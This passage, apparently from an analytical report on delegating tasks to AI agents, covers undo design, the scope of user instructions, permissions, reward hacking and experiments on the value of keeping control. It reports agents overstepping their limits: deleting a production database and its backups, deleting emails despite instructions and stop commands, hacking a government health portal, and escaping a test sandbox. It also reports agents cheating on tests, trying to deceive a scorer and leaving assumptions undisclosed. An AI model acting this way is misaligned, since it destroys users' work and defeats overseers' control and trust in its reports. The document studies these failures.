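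The email task also had the lowest success score, 1.1 points below the assignment, so some of the lost trust may have been disappointment with the email. The task always came second, when the students were still new to the agent. The email was also the only action that reached another person and the only irreversible one, so the study can't separate the effects of visibility and irreversibility. Pochampally and colleagues acknowledge this last problem and call for a factorial experiment that would vary the properties independently.

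Such an experiment needs an action that stays the same while its reversibility, visibility or stakes change. Suppose an agent uses a department's online system to book each student a ten-minute meeting with a professor. Half of the students can cancel until the day of the meeting, and the other half can't cancel at all. Within each half, some students' names appear on a list that the professor and the class can see, while the others' bookings stay private. The researchers assign these conditions at random, and the agent picks the same slot for everyone so that its success is constant. To test stakes as well, the researchers could tell some students that this is their last chance to ask about an exam.

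Let *a* be the average wish for approval when the booking is private and cancellable, *b* when it is private and final, *c* when it is public and cancellable, and *d* when it is public and final. If people mind only irreversibility, *b* and *d* will be high. If they mind only visibility, *c* and *d* will be high. If they object only to the combination, only *d* will be high, and the interaction (*d* − *c*) − (*b* − *a*) will be large. The student could undo the practical effect of a cancellable public booking, but it would not be perfectly reversible, since classmates might remember it.

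No published experiment seems to have varied reversibility for people in this way, but *When Interfaces “Act for You”* (2026) tested an assistant whose choices could all be undone. In the experiment, 72 people did three shopping tasks with an assistant that either recommended products or put them in the cart, applied coupons and chose the shipping itself. Participants could edit or undo any of its choices, and nobody paid for anything. Even so, when the assistant acted with only a brief statement of what it was doing, trust was 0.35 points lower than when it recommended, perceived control was 0.61 points lower and unease was 0.75 points higher, on five-point scales. Participants also finished about 26 seconds sooner when it acted this way.

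Other participants, who saw a preview of each action and a short reason for it, trusted the assistant about 0.6 points more when it acted than when it recommended, although they were still more uneasy when it acted. The exact figures need some caution, because the paper also reports an average transparency rating of 5.18 on a scale it says ends at 5. If the figures are right, they suggest that being able to undo an action doesn't stop people from minding it, and that a preview helps. They don't show how much worse people would have felt without the undo button, since everyone had one.

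There is also evidence that stakes may matter more than the email experiment suggests. Kodandaram, Reddy and colleagues (2026), in *Are We There Yet?*, gave eight blind people a computer-use agent for three weeks and recorded 1,258 commands. In interviews afterwards, some said they had kept it away from banking, passwords and personal documents. The sample was very small, and the agent succeeded at only 52.5% of commands, which could by itself have made them careful. But in the email experiment, Pochampally and colleagues assigned every task, so the students had no chance to refuse one. High stakes may matter mainly because they stop people from giving the agent some tasks at all.

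### Making actions reversible by design

Designers can make an agent's actions easier to undo by delaying their effects or by keeping a copy of what was there before. A draft is the simplest delay. If the assistant leaves its reply in the drafts folder, Ruth can discard it without consequence. Delayed sending holds a finished message for a set time, perhaps ten minutes, during which it stays private and she can stop it. This only helps if she checks her mailbox during those ten minutes. For an assistant that answers mail at three in the morning, it would be better to hold messages until she next opens her mailbox.

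*Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) found that software practitioners care about being able to undo an agent's actions. They can do this with version control, which stores successive versions of a project's files, or with a snapshot, which is a copy of a whole file or disk at one moment. These tools are a large part of why coding agents can work fairly freely. But they restore an earlier state, which a user who has kept working since then may not want.

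Waghmare and Sufi tested this with small, deliberately awkward cases. They let an agent edit a file, had someone else edit a different paragraph, and then restored the snapshot. In all four versions of the test, this removed both edits. A merge that compared the versions kept the later paragraph, but left the decision to a person when both edits fell on the same line. In the version-control system Git, the usual command for undoing the last save removed a colleague's newer version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place. These tests show how undo can fail, not how often it does, but they give a reason to include lost work in *U*, since undoing a $50 error isn't worthwhile if it wipes out $300 of someone's work.

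Backups should be stored where the agent has no permission to write. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026), a catalogue of failures, includes a coding agent that deleted a company's production database and its backups in roughly nine seconds, too fast for anyone to interrupt. The backups gave no protection because the agent could delete them. The same catalogue describes an OpenClaw agent that began deleting a Gmail inbox and continued despite repeated commands to stop. A stop button that works only when the agent cooperates adds very little to *r*.

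Ordinary software can also lose data that users assumed was safe. Waghmare and Sufi closed and reopened a browser tab that held unsaved text. Chromium and Firefox restored text from a plain form field, but the version of Safari they tested did not. None of the three restored text from a rich-text editor. An agent that closes a user's tabs to tidy up may therefore destroy a half-written application in one browser but do no harm in another.

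A refund window leaves the seller in control of whether a purchase is reversed. PYMNTS's *Shoppers Trust Banks Over Retailers to Let AI Buy* attributes shoppers' greater trust in banks' agents partly to banks' long experience with refunds and reimbursements. This is the trade publication's interpretation, but it is plausible because a buyer who can dispute a charge doesn't depend entirely on the seller's goodwill.

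### Does easy undo make people careless?

Suppose Ruth used to read every booking before the assistant made it and caught 80% of the mistakes, so a $200 mistake cost her $40 on average. Then the airline introduces $5 cancellations, so she lets the assistant book and checks the bookings afterwards. Leaving aside the value of her time, she saves money only if she catches and cancels more than about 82% of the mistakes. If she checks less carefully and catches 60%, a mistake costs her $83 on average, about twice as much as before.

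Ruth may also let the assistant book more trips. That could raise her total losses even if each mistake costs her less, but it isn't necessarily careless, since she also gets more trips booked. The worrying change is in *r*, because although an undo button raises the chance that she could fix a mistake, it may make her less likely to look for one.

It is unclear whether people behave this way with agents. In *When Interfaces “Act for You”*, participants were more likely to reverse one of the assistant's choices when it acted than when it recommended, so they hadn't stopped paying attention. But they also had more to reverse when it acted, and the session lasted about ten minutes, in a laboratory with an eye tracker. An experiment on carelessness would have to run for weeks, give only some users an undo button, plant a few errors and count how many each group found.

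In *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested agents directly with requests such as cancelling the flight reservation for Sophia Silva, when two reservations matched the name. The search results showed one reservation but gave the total as two. For 13 agents, the researchers compared a cancellation tool whose description warned that the action was permanent with one whose action the agent could undo with a restore tool.

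Agents that had held back from the permanent action went ahead more often when they could undo it. They mostly didn't tell the user afterwards about the other matching reservation. Going ahead would have been reasonable if they had, because the user could then have asked for the first one back. Of the 12 agents that acted in this situation, 11 mentioned the other match in at most half of the runs in which they acted. The comparison did not include the newest Claude and GPT models, which opened the second record every time and never acted when they had the permanent tool.

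Zhao and colleagues hold that an agent may act on an unconfirmed assumption if it discloses the assumption while the user can still reverse the action. In Ruth's case, the assistant would tell her which Sophia Silva's flight it had cancelled, that there was another person with that name, and how long she had to restore the booking.

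## What an instruction authorizes an agent to do

If Ruth asks her assistant to cancel Sophia Silva's flight and two travellers have that name, her request doesn't specify whose flight to cancel. Most requests leave gaps like this because nobody lists every action an agent may take to reach a goal. The scope of a request is the set of actions the user has authorized the agent to take to carry it out. It includes what the user asked for or implied, and excludes anything the agent had good reason to think the user would refuse.

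Suppose Ruth writes, "Book me a flight to Denver for the talk, for under $400." Her assistant can use her mailbox, her calendar and her card.

| What the assistant does | Did she ask for it or imply it? | Do its permissions allow it? | Would she have refused? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buys a direct flight for $380 | Asked | Yes | No |
| Opens her calendar to check the date | Implied | Yes | No |
| Buys a $380 ticket with a night in an airport on the way | Asked, going by her words alone | Yes | Yes |
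| Enrols her in the airline's free loyalty scheme | No | Yes | Probably not |
| Asks the organiser to pay for the flight | No | Yes | Yes |
| Moves money out of her savings to cover the fare | No | No | Yes |

An itinerary with a night in an airport fits Ruth's words but falls outside the scope of her instruction, since any sensible assistant would know she didn't mean it. Joining the loyalty scheme is also outside the scope, even though she wouldn't much mind. But an objection nobody could have predicted doesn't narrow the scope. If Ruth dislikes an airline and has never mentioned it, an assistant that books it has made a disappointing choice within its authority. A workable test is whether a careful assistant, knowing what Ruth had told it, would have believed she wanted it to take that action.

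An agent overreaches when it does more than its instruction authorizes. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) separates action overreach, such as phoning an airport when the task didn't call for it, from data overreach, such as reading someone's bank activity to help with a trip budget. Data overreach is easier to miss because nothing looks different afterwards. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) treats the risk as one of authorization rather than capability. An agent can complete its task and still do damage through steps the user never authorized, so a more capable model isn't necessarily safer.

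In 498 (7.5%) of the failures that Mittal and colleagues extracted from Reddit, the agent acted outside the intended scope of its task, and in 88 (1.3%) it bypassed or disabled security controls. In another 52 (0.8%) it exceeded its role, for example by changing a piece of work when the user had wanted only recommendations. The agent asked for permission or input unnecessarily in only 81 (1.2%). These counts don't prove that agents overstep more often than they ask unnecessarily, because people have little reason to post about an unneeded question.

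### Actual and apparent authority

Lawyers have long had to determine what a human agent may do for a principal, the person who appointed them. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), an influential summary of US law, distinguishes two kinds of authority. An agent has actual authority to do something if the agent reasonably believes, from what the principal has communicated, that the principal wants it done. An agent has apparent authority if a third party reasonably believes the agent is authorized and that belief is traceable to something the principal said or did.

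Suppose Ruth tells a travel agency that her clerk, Tom, books her flights, and privately tells Tom never to spend more than $400. Tom buys a $900 ticket. He had no actual authority to spend that much, but the agency had good reason to think he did, so Ruth owes it the $900 and can try to recover her loss from Tom.

The test for the scope of a request is close to the test for actual authority. Technical permission bears a much weaker resemblance to apparent authority. The two are similar in some cases, since an airline's website will accept Ruth's card from her assistant whatever she has told the assistant in private. But apparent authority depends on another person's belief, and when an assistant deletes a file, there may be no other person involved, only an operating system that checks a setting.

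The remedies also differ. Tom is liable to Ruth if he exceeds his instructions, which is partly why she can leave them loose. An AI agent has no money and owes her no legal duty. The *Restatement*'s commentary treats a computer program as an instrument of whoever uses it, so Ruth can't recover her loss from the AI agent, though she may have a claim against the company that sold it. It is also unclear whether a model believes anything, so for AI agents it is better to ask what a reasonable person would have understood from the same instructions.

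### How software practitioners judge a request

For *Let the Agent Do It?*, researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners, half of them working in Sweden, between June and August 2026. They then surveyed 115 practitioners, of whom 107 went on to the questions about permissions. Almost half of the interviewees described a partial understanding, or none, of what their agents do. The survey respondents were more confident, and 73% believed they understood fully.

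Few practitioners could predict everything an action would do, so they relied on clues, especially whether the action fit the task. One interviewee would probably grant a permission that made sense for the job and decline one that seemed unrelated. In the survey, 67.3% were less likely to allow an action that didn't match the task, and 63.6% checked unexpected requests more carefully.

Participants also considered the consequences. Nearly everyone (98.1%) was more willing to grant read-only access, while 69.2% were less likely to let an agent delete files and 23.4% would never allow it. One interviewee's agent had once asked to delete the whole C drive. This interviewee asks the agent to explain any proposed deletion, prefers to do it personally if the reason is good, and keeps backups so that mistakes are recoverable. The researchers recommend that permission prompts show whether the user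 can reverse an action.

Reading isn't always harmless. Almost all respondents were comfortable with read-only access in general, but 61.7% would never let an agent see sensitive data, and 58.9% would never let it see email or other personal information. These answers are consistent if people worry about whether harm can be undone, since a backup can't make a leaked password secret again. Those who would never share email would have to rule out Ruth's assistant entirely, but the respondents were software practitioners thinking largely of coding tools, which seldom need access to a mailbox.

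Some interviewees had seen an agent go beyond its task without violating its permissions. One gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, and it changed others as well. Another found that an agent with full permission created extra files and edited the project's README, the file that introduces the project. Narrower access would have prevented the first problem but would hardly have helped with the second, because an agent working on a project often has good reason to create files there. The interviewees objected to agents doing things that didn't serve the task, and permissions can't always prevent that because they mostly limit where an agent can act.

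The study can't show how common this is. It relies on volunteers' own accounts, and the researchers dropped the survey question about unexpected behaviour because the ready-made answers were too restrictive.

### Sending, tidying and refusing

Suppose Ruth tells her assistant, "Write to my manager about the missed deadline and send it." The assistant does what she said, but she is annoyed that she didn't see the email first. The students who asked OpenClaw to email a professor were in the same position, and nearly all of them had wanted a preview.

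Whether an assistant may send an email without showing the user a draft depends on how much her instruction settles about the content. If she says "Tell the organiser yes", she leaves open no choice she is likely to care about, so the assistant may send the reply. If she asks for an email about a deadline, it might blame a colleague, promise a new date or apologise for something that wasn't her fault, and all three would fit her request. A careful human assistant would show her the draft, unless she had said not to. Waiting for her approval can cause a long delay if she is on a plane, but usually a short one if she is at her desk.

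If a user reads an email her agent sent and decides to stand by it, she has ratified it, and the law treats it much as if she had authorized it from the start. She may still feel delegation regret, because she only approved the choice after the agent had made it.

Suppose a programmer asks an agent to tidy a repository, the store of a project's files and their history. The agent removes temporary files and duplicates, then deletes a folder called "old" that held the only copy of three weeks' work. The request clearly allowed some deletion, but only of files the agent had good reason to think useless, and a folder's name is weak evidence of that. The agent could have checked the project's history for another copy. It could also have moved the folder to an archive, which would have left the repository just as tidy. When two methods do a job about equally well but only one is easy to undo, a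 vague request is best read as authorizing that one.

A refusal can be as vague as a request. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* was debugging with OpenAI's Codex and refused several of its requests. After a while, Codex stopped asking but kept working. The interviewee felt that Codex had worked around the refusals, though an agent can continue after a refusal without bypassing it.

Suppose Ruth refuses to let her assistant buy a $600 ticket, and it finds one for $380. She wanted it to find another way to the same goal. But if she refuses to let it open her bank statements, and it reconstructs her spending from receipts in her mailbox, it has obtained the information she was trying to keep from it. A "no" button doesn't record which kind of refusal she meant. The researchers suggest letting users choose between denying one action and ruling out a whole approach. Until users have that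 choice, an agent should assume that a refusal covers other ways of producing the result the user probably objected to.

### Instructions and enforced boundaries

An instruction is text that the model takes into account when it chooses its next action. An enforced boundary is a limit in the harness, the operating system or an outside service that applies no matter what the model chooses. A $400 spending limit is an instruction if the user only types it into the chat, and an enforced boundary if the user's card declines any larger charge.

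Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, relied only on an instruction to restrain an OpenClaw agent when she connected it to her inbox in February 2026. According to TechBriefly (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and added "don't action until I tell you to." It deleted more than 200 emails. Willison (2026) reproduced her screenshot, which shows that as she asked the agent what it was doing, it was setting out to delete everything older than 15 February that wasn't on its keep list. She couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was working on.

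Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* attributes the deletion to context compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the software summarizes the earlier part of a long session, and in this case the summary left out her instruction. The OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) classes the case as a malfunction in which the agent ignored a critical safety rule, though if the compaction account is right, the rule was no longer in the text the agent was working from.

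The agent had no authority to delete anything, because losing an instruction doesn't cancel it, but it still had permission to delete mail. Read-only access to the mailbox would have prevented deletions even after the agent lost Yue's instruction. Fortune (2026) reported that she called the episode a "rookie mistake," since the agent had worked well for weeks on a test inbox. Her test was reasonable evidence of how well the agent sorted mail, but much poorer evidence of whether it would retain her instruction during a longer session in a bigger inbox.

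Clear wording still helps a great deal. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) had OpenAI's Astra model play chess in a test of "your ability." The model used a chess engine, a separate chess-playing program, in all 20 games. After Hoang defined "your ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, it didn't use the engine in any of five games. The model may therefore have taken "ability" to include its tools, but it never disclosed the engine in its final output, which makes this explanation less convincing.

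*Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on cybersecurity tasks and told them not to cheat. The strictest version of the instruction cut the rate of cheating from 33.0% to 8.5%, but four models cheated more when told not to. Ruth could accept an 8.5% failure rate for an instruction about her taste in hotels, but to prevent an agent from deleting her email, she needs a boundary that holds even if the agent ignores her instructions.

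### When agents go where nobody sent them

In September 2026, OpenAI disclosed six cases of unexpected or concerning behaviour in its models (ABC News, *OpenAI flags concerning new AI behavior*, 2026). These were its first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*, 2026). In October, OpenAI disclosed four more cases, involving financial, medical and government data. It rated two of them as critical but didn't discover or disclose them until months later (Forlini, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, 2026).

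The Australian government revealed in September that an OpenAI agent had hacked its Medicare Statistics Portal in June and accessed both public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*). The agent was working on a health research task (Health Tech World, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacks government health portal*). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized OpenAI for taking "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*).

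A request for health research implies permission to read what a government publishes, but not to open its private files. In this case, no user could have authorized opening the files, because they belonged to someone else. Ruth can let her assistant read her own mail but not the organiser's, however clearly she words the request.

These disclosures show that agents sometimes seriously overreach on ordinary assignments, but they can't show how often, because they include only what OpenAI noticed and chose to report.

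### Cheating and overreach

A related failure is reward hacking, which *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI models for safety, measures it in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. In December 2026 the tracker covered 20 models and gave the share of runs in which each one cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The table also includes rates from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026).

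| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The gap between the highest and lowest rates is far too large to be chance. Small differences are less reliable, since the confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 alone runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan designed the scenarios to detect cheating, so the rates don't carry over directly to everyday work. Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself but also sells private evaluations to AI developers.

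Cheating and overreach can occur separately. Suppose Ruth asks for the cheapest of ten hotels, and the assistant looks up two and invents prices for the rest. It has cheated, because the list looks complete, but it has not exceeded its authority. If it instead checks all ten honestly and then books one without being asked, it has overreached without cheating.

Some failures involve both overreach and cheating. Faisal describes a test in which an agent told to free up space in shared file storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, then finished without filing a report. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment, attacked the company Hugging Face, and looked for ways to deceive the test's scorer. Gray Swan counts crossing a forbidden boundary as a form of cheating, so its rates include some overreach, but not cases where an agent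 does its task honestly and then does something extra.

Ruth needs one precaution against the assistant booking a hotel she didn't ask for and another against it inventing prices. Taking away its access to her card would prevent the booking. To catch invented prices, she would have to look up a few of the eight herself.

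## Experiments on deciding oneself or letting an algorithm decide

People can say they value control without giving anything up, so economists and psychologists run experiments in which keeping control costs money. Participants do a task that pays for right answers, such as picking the better of two options or forecasting a number. They learn how accurate an algorithm is and get some idea of their own accuracy, from practice or from the researchers. Then they choose whether to answer themselves or let the algorithm answer. The choice is binding, so participants who delegate earn whatever the algorithm's answer earns, even if they would have answered differently.

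Suppose a right answer pays $10. The participant is right 60% of the time and the algorithm 70%, so her own answer is worth $6 on average and the algorithm's is worth $7. If she keeps the decision, the $1 she gives up on average is her control premium. Dislike of risk can't explain this choice, because both options pay either $10 or nothing, and the algorithm pays the $10 more often.

A single choice shows only that control was worth at least $1 to her. To find the most she would pay, researchers can vary the algorithm's accuracy until she is as likely to delegate as not. If *V* is the prize, *p* is her own accuracy and *q* is the algorithm's accuracy at that point, then

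control premium = (*q* − *p*)*V*.

If she becomes indifferent when the algorithm is right 85% of the time, her premium is $2.50. But *p* has to be the accuracy she believes she has. If she thinks she is also right 85% of the time, she expects to earn as much by deciding herself, so she is overconfident rather than paying for control.

### What people pay to keep control

In *The intrinsic value of choice*, Bobadilla-Suarez, Sunstein and Sharot (2017) showed pairs of coloured shapes to 54 participants, of whom 50 finished, and asked them to work out the rule, if there was one, that made some shapes better than others. There was no rule, so everyone was right half the time. In one block of rounds, participants won £10 for choosing the right shape and nothing for choosing the wrong one. In the other, they lost £10 for choosing the wrong shape and nothing for choosing the right one. After 120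 practice rounds, they could hand each new pair to a different algorithm, whose accuracy and fee appeared on the screen.

Half of the algorithms on offer were worth more than a guess after the fee, so a participant who cared only about money would have delegated half the time. Participants delegated 29% of the time in each block. Almost all their mistakes were failures to delegate. In the gain block, they kept 47% of the decisions they should have delegated and delegated only 5% of those they should have kept.

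On average, participants became indifferent when the algorithm was worth £8.15, which is about what a free algorithm with 82% accuracy would earn. Their own guess was worth £5, so the premium was £3.15. It was £4.18 in the loss block, though people varied so much that the two figures don't differ significantly. Some of the premium came from overconfidence, since participants thought they were right 57% of the time. Allowing for that lowers the premiums to £2.50 and £3.53. Participants actually lost much less, about £0.70 per decision, because many of the algorithms were either not worth using or so good that participants did use them.

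Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues think participants knew they were paying for control, because their estimates of how well they had delegated were right on average. That conclusion goes a little too far, since each person's estimate correlated only weakly with how well that person had done (0.27 for gains and 0.38 for losses). Participants also saw the shapes before choosing who would decide. Someone who thinks she is right 57% of the time overall may still feel 80% sure about a particular orange triangle, and an overall estimate doesn't measure her confidence in individual choices.

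People also give up money to make decisions themselves rather than leave them to someone else. In an experiment by Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014), summarized by Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues, participants bet on either their own answer to a quiz question or a partner's. Given their beliefs about themselves and their partners, they would have maximized their expected earnings by betting on themselves 56.4% of the time. They did so 64.9% of the time and gave up 8% to 15% of those earnings.

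### A delegate with other interests

Human delegates, unlike an algorithm that picks shapes, often have something to gain from their choice. Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013), in *The Lure of Authority*, studied such delegates in an experiment with 504 participants, mostly students in Zurich. A "principal" and an "agent", both of them people, faced 36 cards. One lay face up and paid each of them 10 points. Among the 35 face-down cards, the principal's best card paid her 40 points, the agent's best card paid him 40, and the rest paid nothing. Each player could buy a chance of seeing all the cards, and the price rose steeply as the chance increased. The player with authority then picked a card, and the other could only recommend one. The principal began each round with the authority and could give it to the agent, but couldn't take it back in that round.

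Giving away the right to decide can earn the principal more, because an agent who can't be overruled has more reason to look at the cards. The principal then spends less on looking herself, and she loses little when the agent picks his favourite card if it pays her nearly as much as her own favourite. The researchers varied how much each player earned from the other's favourite.

| Agent's favourite pays principal | Principal's favourite pays agent | Should she delegate? | How often she did | Earnings when she kept authority | Earnings when she delegated |
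|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | No | 16.3% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | No | 13.9% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | Yes | 35.5% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | Yes | 42.7% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

When principals should have delegated, those who did earned 30% to 45% more than those who didn't. But principals chose for themselves whether to delegate, and those who did may have played better in other ways. So Fehr and colleagues also asked principals how hard they expected the agent to search, and used the answers to calculate what each principal who kept authority could have expected to earn by delegating. Delegating would have been better in 68% of these cases when each player's favourite paid the other 35 points, and in 92% when the principal's favourite paid the agent only 20.

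When both players earn 35 from the other's favourite, 100% delegation is a demanding benchmark, because the principal would gain only 0.7 points by delegating, on earnings of about 23, if everyone played as the theory assumes. Few people would notice so small a gain. In the bottom row of the table the predicted gain is 2.3 points, so failure to delegate there is better evidence of reluctance. Practice increased delegation somewhat. In a 50-round version with a larger gain from delegating, 32 principals delegated 56.5% of the time over the last 25 rounds.

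Part of the reluctance seems to come from a dislike of being overruled. When a principal had seen the cards and the agent still picked his own favourite, she was less likely to delegate in the next round than if she had seen nothing, although she earned the same from the card either way. Principals also delegated more in a version where they never saw the cards after delegating, even though delegating was less profitable there. An AI agent can similarly overrule its user by booking one hotel when she has already found a better one. It could avoid some of this by asking what she has found before it starts.

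Choices in the card game reflect both the wish to decide and other motives, such as attitudes to risk. In *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*, Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) separated these by finding the point at which each person was indifferent between keeping a decision and delegating it. They then had the same person put a price on the two resulting gambles, with no decision attached. If she priced the delegation gamble higher, the difference was the value she had placed on the right to decide. They found that people value decision rights beyond what those rights help them earn.

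Meemann, in *On the economic value of decision rights*, a thesis built on a similar two-stage experiment, found that the value people place on deciding for themselves varies with the size of the stakes, with risk, and with whether they face gains or losses. The results for losses seem to conflict. DeCaro, DeCaro and colleagues (2020), in *Procedural and economic utilities in consequentialist choice*, found that having a choice made people more satisfied when they gained money but not when they lost it, whereas the participants who picked shapes paid at least as much for control over losses as over gains. Both results could be right, since people may pay to make an unpleasant choice themselves and then get no satisfaction from it.

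### Algorithms that make mistakes

Algorithm aversion is reluctance to use an algorithm that performs at least as well as the human alternative. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey made the idea well known in 2015 with a paper subtitled *People Erroneously Avoid Algorithms After Seeing Them Err*. Their participants avoided a forecasting model after watching it make mistakes, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. In 2018 the same researchers found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. The 2018 model was a simple linear regression, and the algorithms in both studies were far more limited than an AI agent.

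The 2018 result held up in a later replication. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues, 2025) asked 280 people to forecast hourly bicycle rentals from the weather and the time of day, with a bonus of up to £5 for accuracy. Rentals averaged 190 an hour, and participants learned that the model was off by 80 on average. Some had to make a single choice between the model's numbers and their own for all 20 forecasts, and 51.1% of them chose the model. Among people who could adjust each of the model's forecasts by up to 50 bicycles, 73.9% chose it. Showing people charts of the model's logic made little difference, with 63.9% of those who saw them choosing the model, compared with 60.2% of those who didn't.

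The average error was 128 bicycles in the group that couldn't adjust the model and 110 in the group that could. If the model was about as accurate as advertised on these 20 forecasts, the people in the first group who turned it down must have been off by about 179. If those who turned it down in the second group did equally badly, the people who used and adjusted the model were off by about 85. On this rough estimate, letting people adjust the model added about 5 bicycles to the average error of those who would have used it anyway, and cut the error by more than 90 for those who would otherwise have turned it down.

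A third group saw every forecast and could change it by any amount. Its average error was 100, so these participants would mostly have done better to leave the forecasts unchanged. In the pricing experiment, too, people who could override without limit lost money by doing so. Allowing only small changes may therefore work better than allowing any change, though the people who used the model with a 50-bicycle limit had chosen to use it, unlike the group with no limit.

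This replication is weaker evidence about the 2015 finding, because no participant saw the model make a mistake before choosing. It also may not show "aversion", since participants knew the model's average error but not their own. Someone who turns down a model that is off by 80 because she expects to be off by 60 is overestimating her own forecasting, not objecting to algorithms, and she might change her mind if she saw her own score.

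### An algorithm compared with whom?

People can seem averse to AI in one experiment and keen on it in another because the experiments offer different alternatives to it. Candrian and Scherer (2022), in *Rise of the machines*, compared delegating to an AI with delegating to another person. In three studies, people preferred to delegate to the AI, especially when a decision could lead to losses. They explain this preference by social risk, the risk of depending on someone who may have motives of their own.

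In the card game, agents who had authority and had seen the cards picked their own favourite 97% of the time, which shows that this risk can be real. An algorithm with no stake in the outcome doesn't pose this risk, but an assistant whose maker earns a commission on hotel bookings may.

Suppose 100 people are each right 60% of the time, while an AI and a human expert are each right 70% of the time. Thirty of the people would let the expert decide, and 45 would let the AI decide. The other 55 would refuse to let the AI decide, even though it is right more often than they are. From these results, a researcher could truthfully report either that people prefer AI to experts or that most people won't let AI decide.

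The gap may also be wider for losses only because people delegate less to the expert. If the prospect of a loss cuts the number of people delegating to the expert from 30 to 20 and leaves the number delegating to the AI at 45, the AI's lead grows from 15 to 25 even though nobody likes it any better. The shapes experiment fits this interpretation, since participants delegated to algorithms equally often with gains and with losses, but it is only weak evidence because it involved no human delegates.

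Candrian and Scherer also found that explaining how the delegate reaches its decisions increased delegation to humans but not to AI. This finding and the small effect of the bicycle charts are some reason to doubt that explanations alone will persuade people to let an AI decide.

If Ruth books her own trips now, the experiments on keeping a decision are more relevant to her. If Tom has always booked them, she gave up the decision long ago, and the question is whether she prefers the assistant to Tom. Preferences about advice don't settle either case.

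### Paying people to delegate to language models

In the shapes and bicycle experiments, researchers told participants how accurate the algorithm was. Nobody can tell Ruth how often her assistant will choose what she would have chosen, because that depends on her tastes and on how well she has described them. *Should I State or Should I Show?* (Ellis and Huang, 2026) tested whether people can judge this for themselves.

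The 267 American participants first chose one lottery from each of 13 pairs, which might offer a guaranteed sum or a chance of a larger one. Then they wrote instructions telling an AI agent how to choose for them. The researchers set up two agents for each person, both running Claude Opus 4.5, and gave one the 13 choices and the other the written instructions. Participants picked which agent should act for them, then made their own choices from 13 new pairs. Each participant's bonus came from one lottery, drawn at random from their own new choices or from those an agent had made for them, so poor instructions could cost them money.

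The agent that had seen a person's past choices matched 74% of their new ones, compared with 71% for the agent with written instructions and 65% for an agent that knew nothing about the person. The written instructions averaged 239 characters and raised the match by only six percentage points, as much as two well-chosen past decisions did. Useful instructions were possible, but people had trouble writing them. When Claude wrote them instead, based on a person's 13 choices, the match rose to 73%.

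They also had trouble telling which agent was better. Among people whose two agents differed in performance, 56% picked the better one, which is not significantly more than the 50% expected by chance. Most people (82%) picked an agent they expected to do at least as well as the other, so their mistakes came from wrong expectations. Those who chose the agent with written instructions thought it was the better one, but on average it was worse.

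This result is less damning than it seems. Each agent made only 13 choices, so a single lottery moves its score by almost eight percentage points, and the average gap between the agents was only three. Many people who picked the worse agent therefore lost very little, and some of the gaps were probably luck. One agent did better than the other for about 195 people, and with a group of that size, the result is also compatible with people picking the better agent up to 63% of the time. A match of 74% also doesn't mean that the agent was wrong about the other 26%, since people don't always choose the same way twice.

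The experiment can't measure a control premium, because participants had no way to refuse both agents. It does provide evidence on how well people judge an agent when they aren't told its accuracy. A person who delegates to a language model has to estimate how well it understands her, and these participants were poor at this even for choices between simple lotteries. A newer model might make better use of the same instructions, but Ellis and Huang got similar results with GPT-5.4, and no model can act on a preference that a person has neither written down nor shown.

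The two models did differ when given instructions that conflicted with a person's past choices. Claude followed the instructions 67% of the time and GPT-5.4 did so 49% of the time. Following either one may be reasonable in a lottery experiment. But if Ruth has always flown in the morning and now writes "afternoon flights only", an assistant that books the morning flight has exceeded its authority.

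### From one choice to an open-ended task

Laboratory premiums probably overstate how often people will refuse to hand over tedious work. Choosing between two shapes takes a second or two, and delegating the choice saved no time, because participants then had to watch a screen for about two seconds while the algorithm "chose". Ruth's assistant might save her an hour. If she values the hour at $30 and the pleasure of choosing her own flight at $3, she will delegate, even though a $3 premium in an experiment would have suggested that she would choose for herself. Bobadilla-Suarez and colleagues expect the value of choosing to fall, and perhaps turn negative, when choosing is unpleasant.

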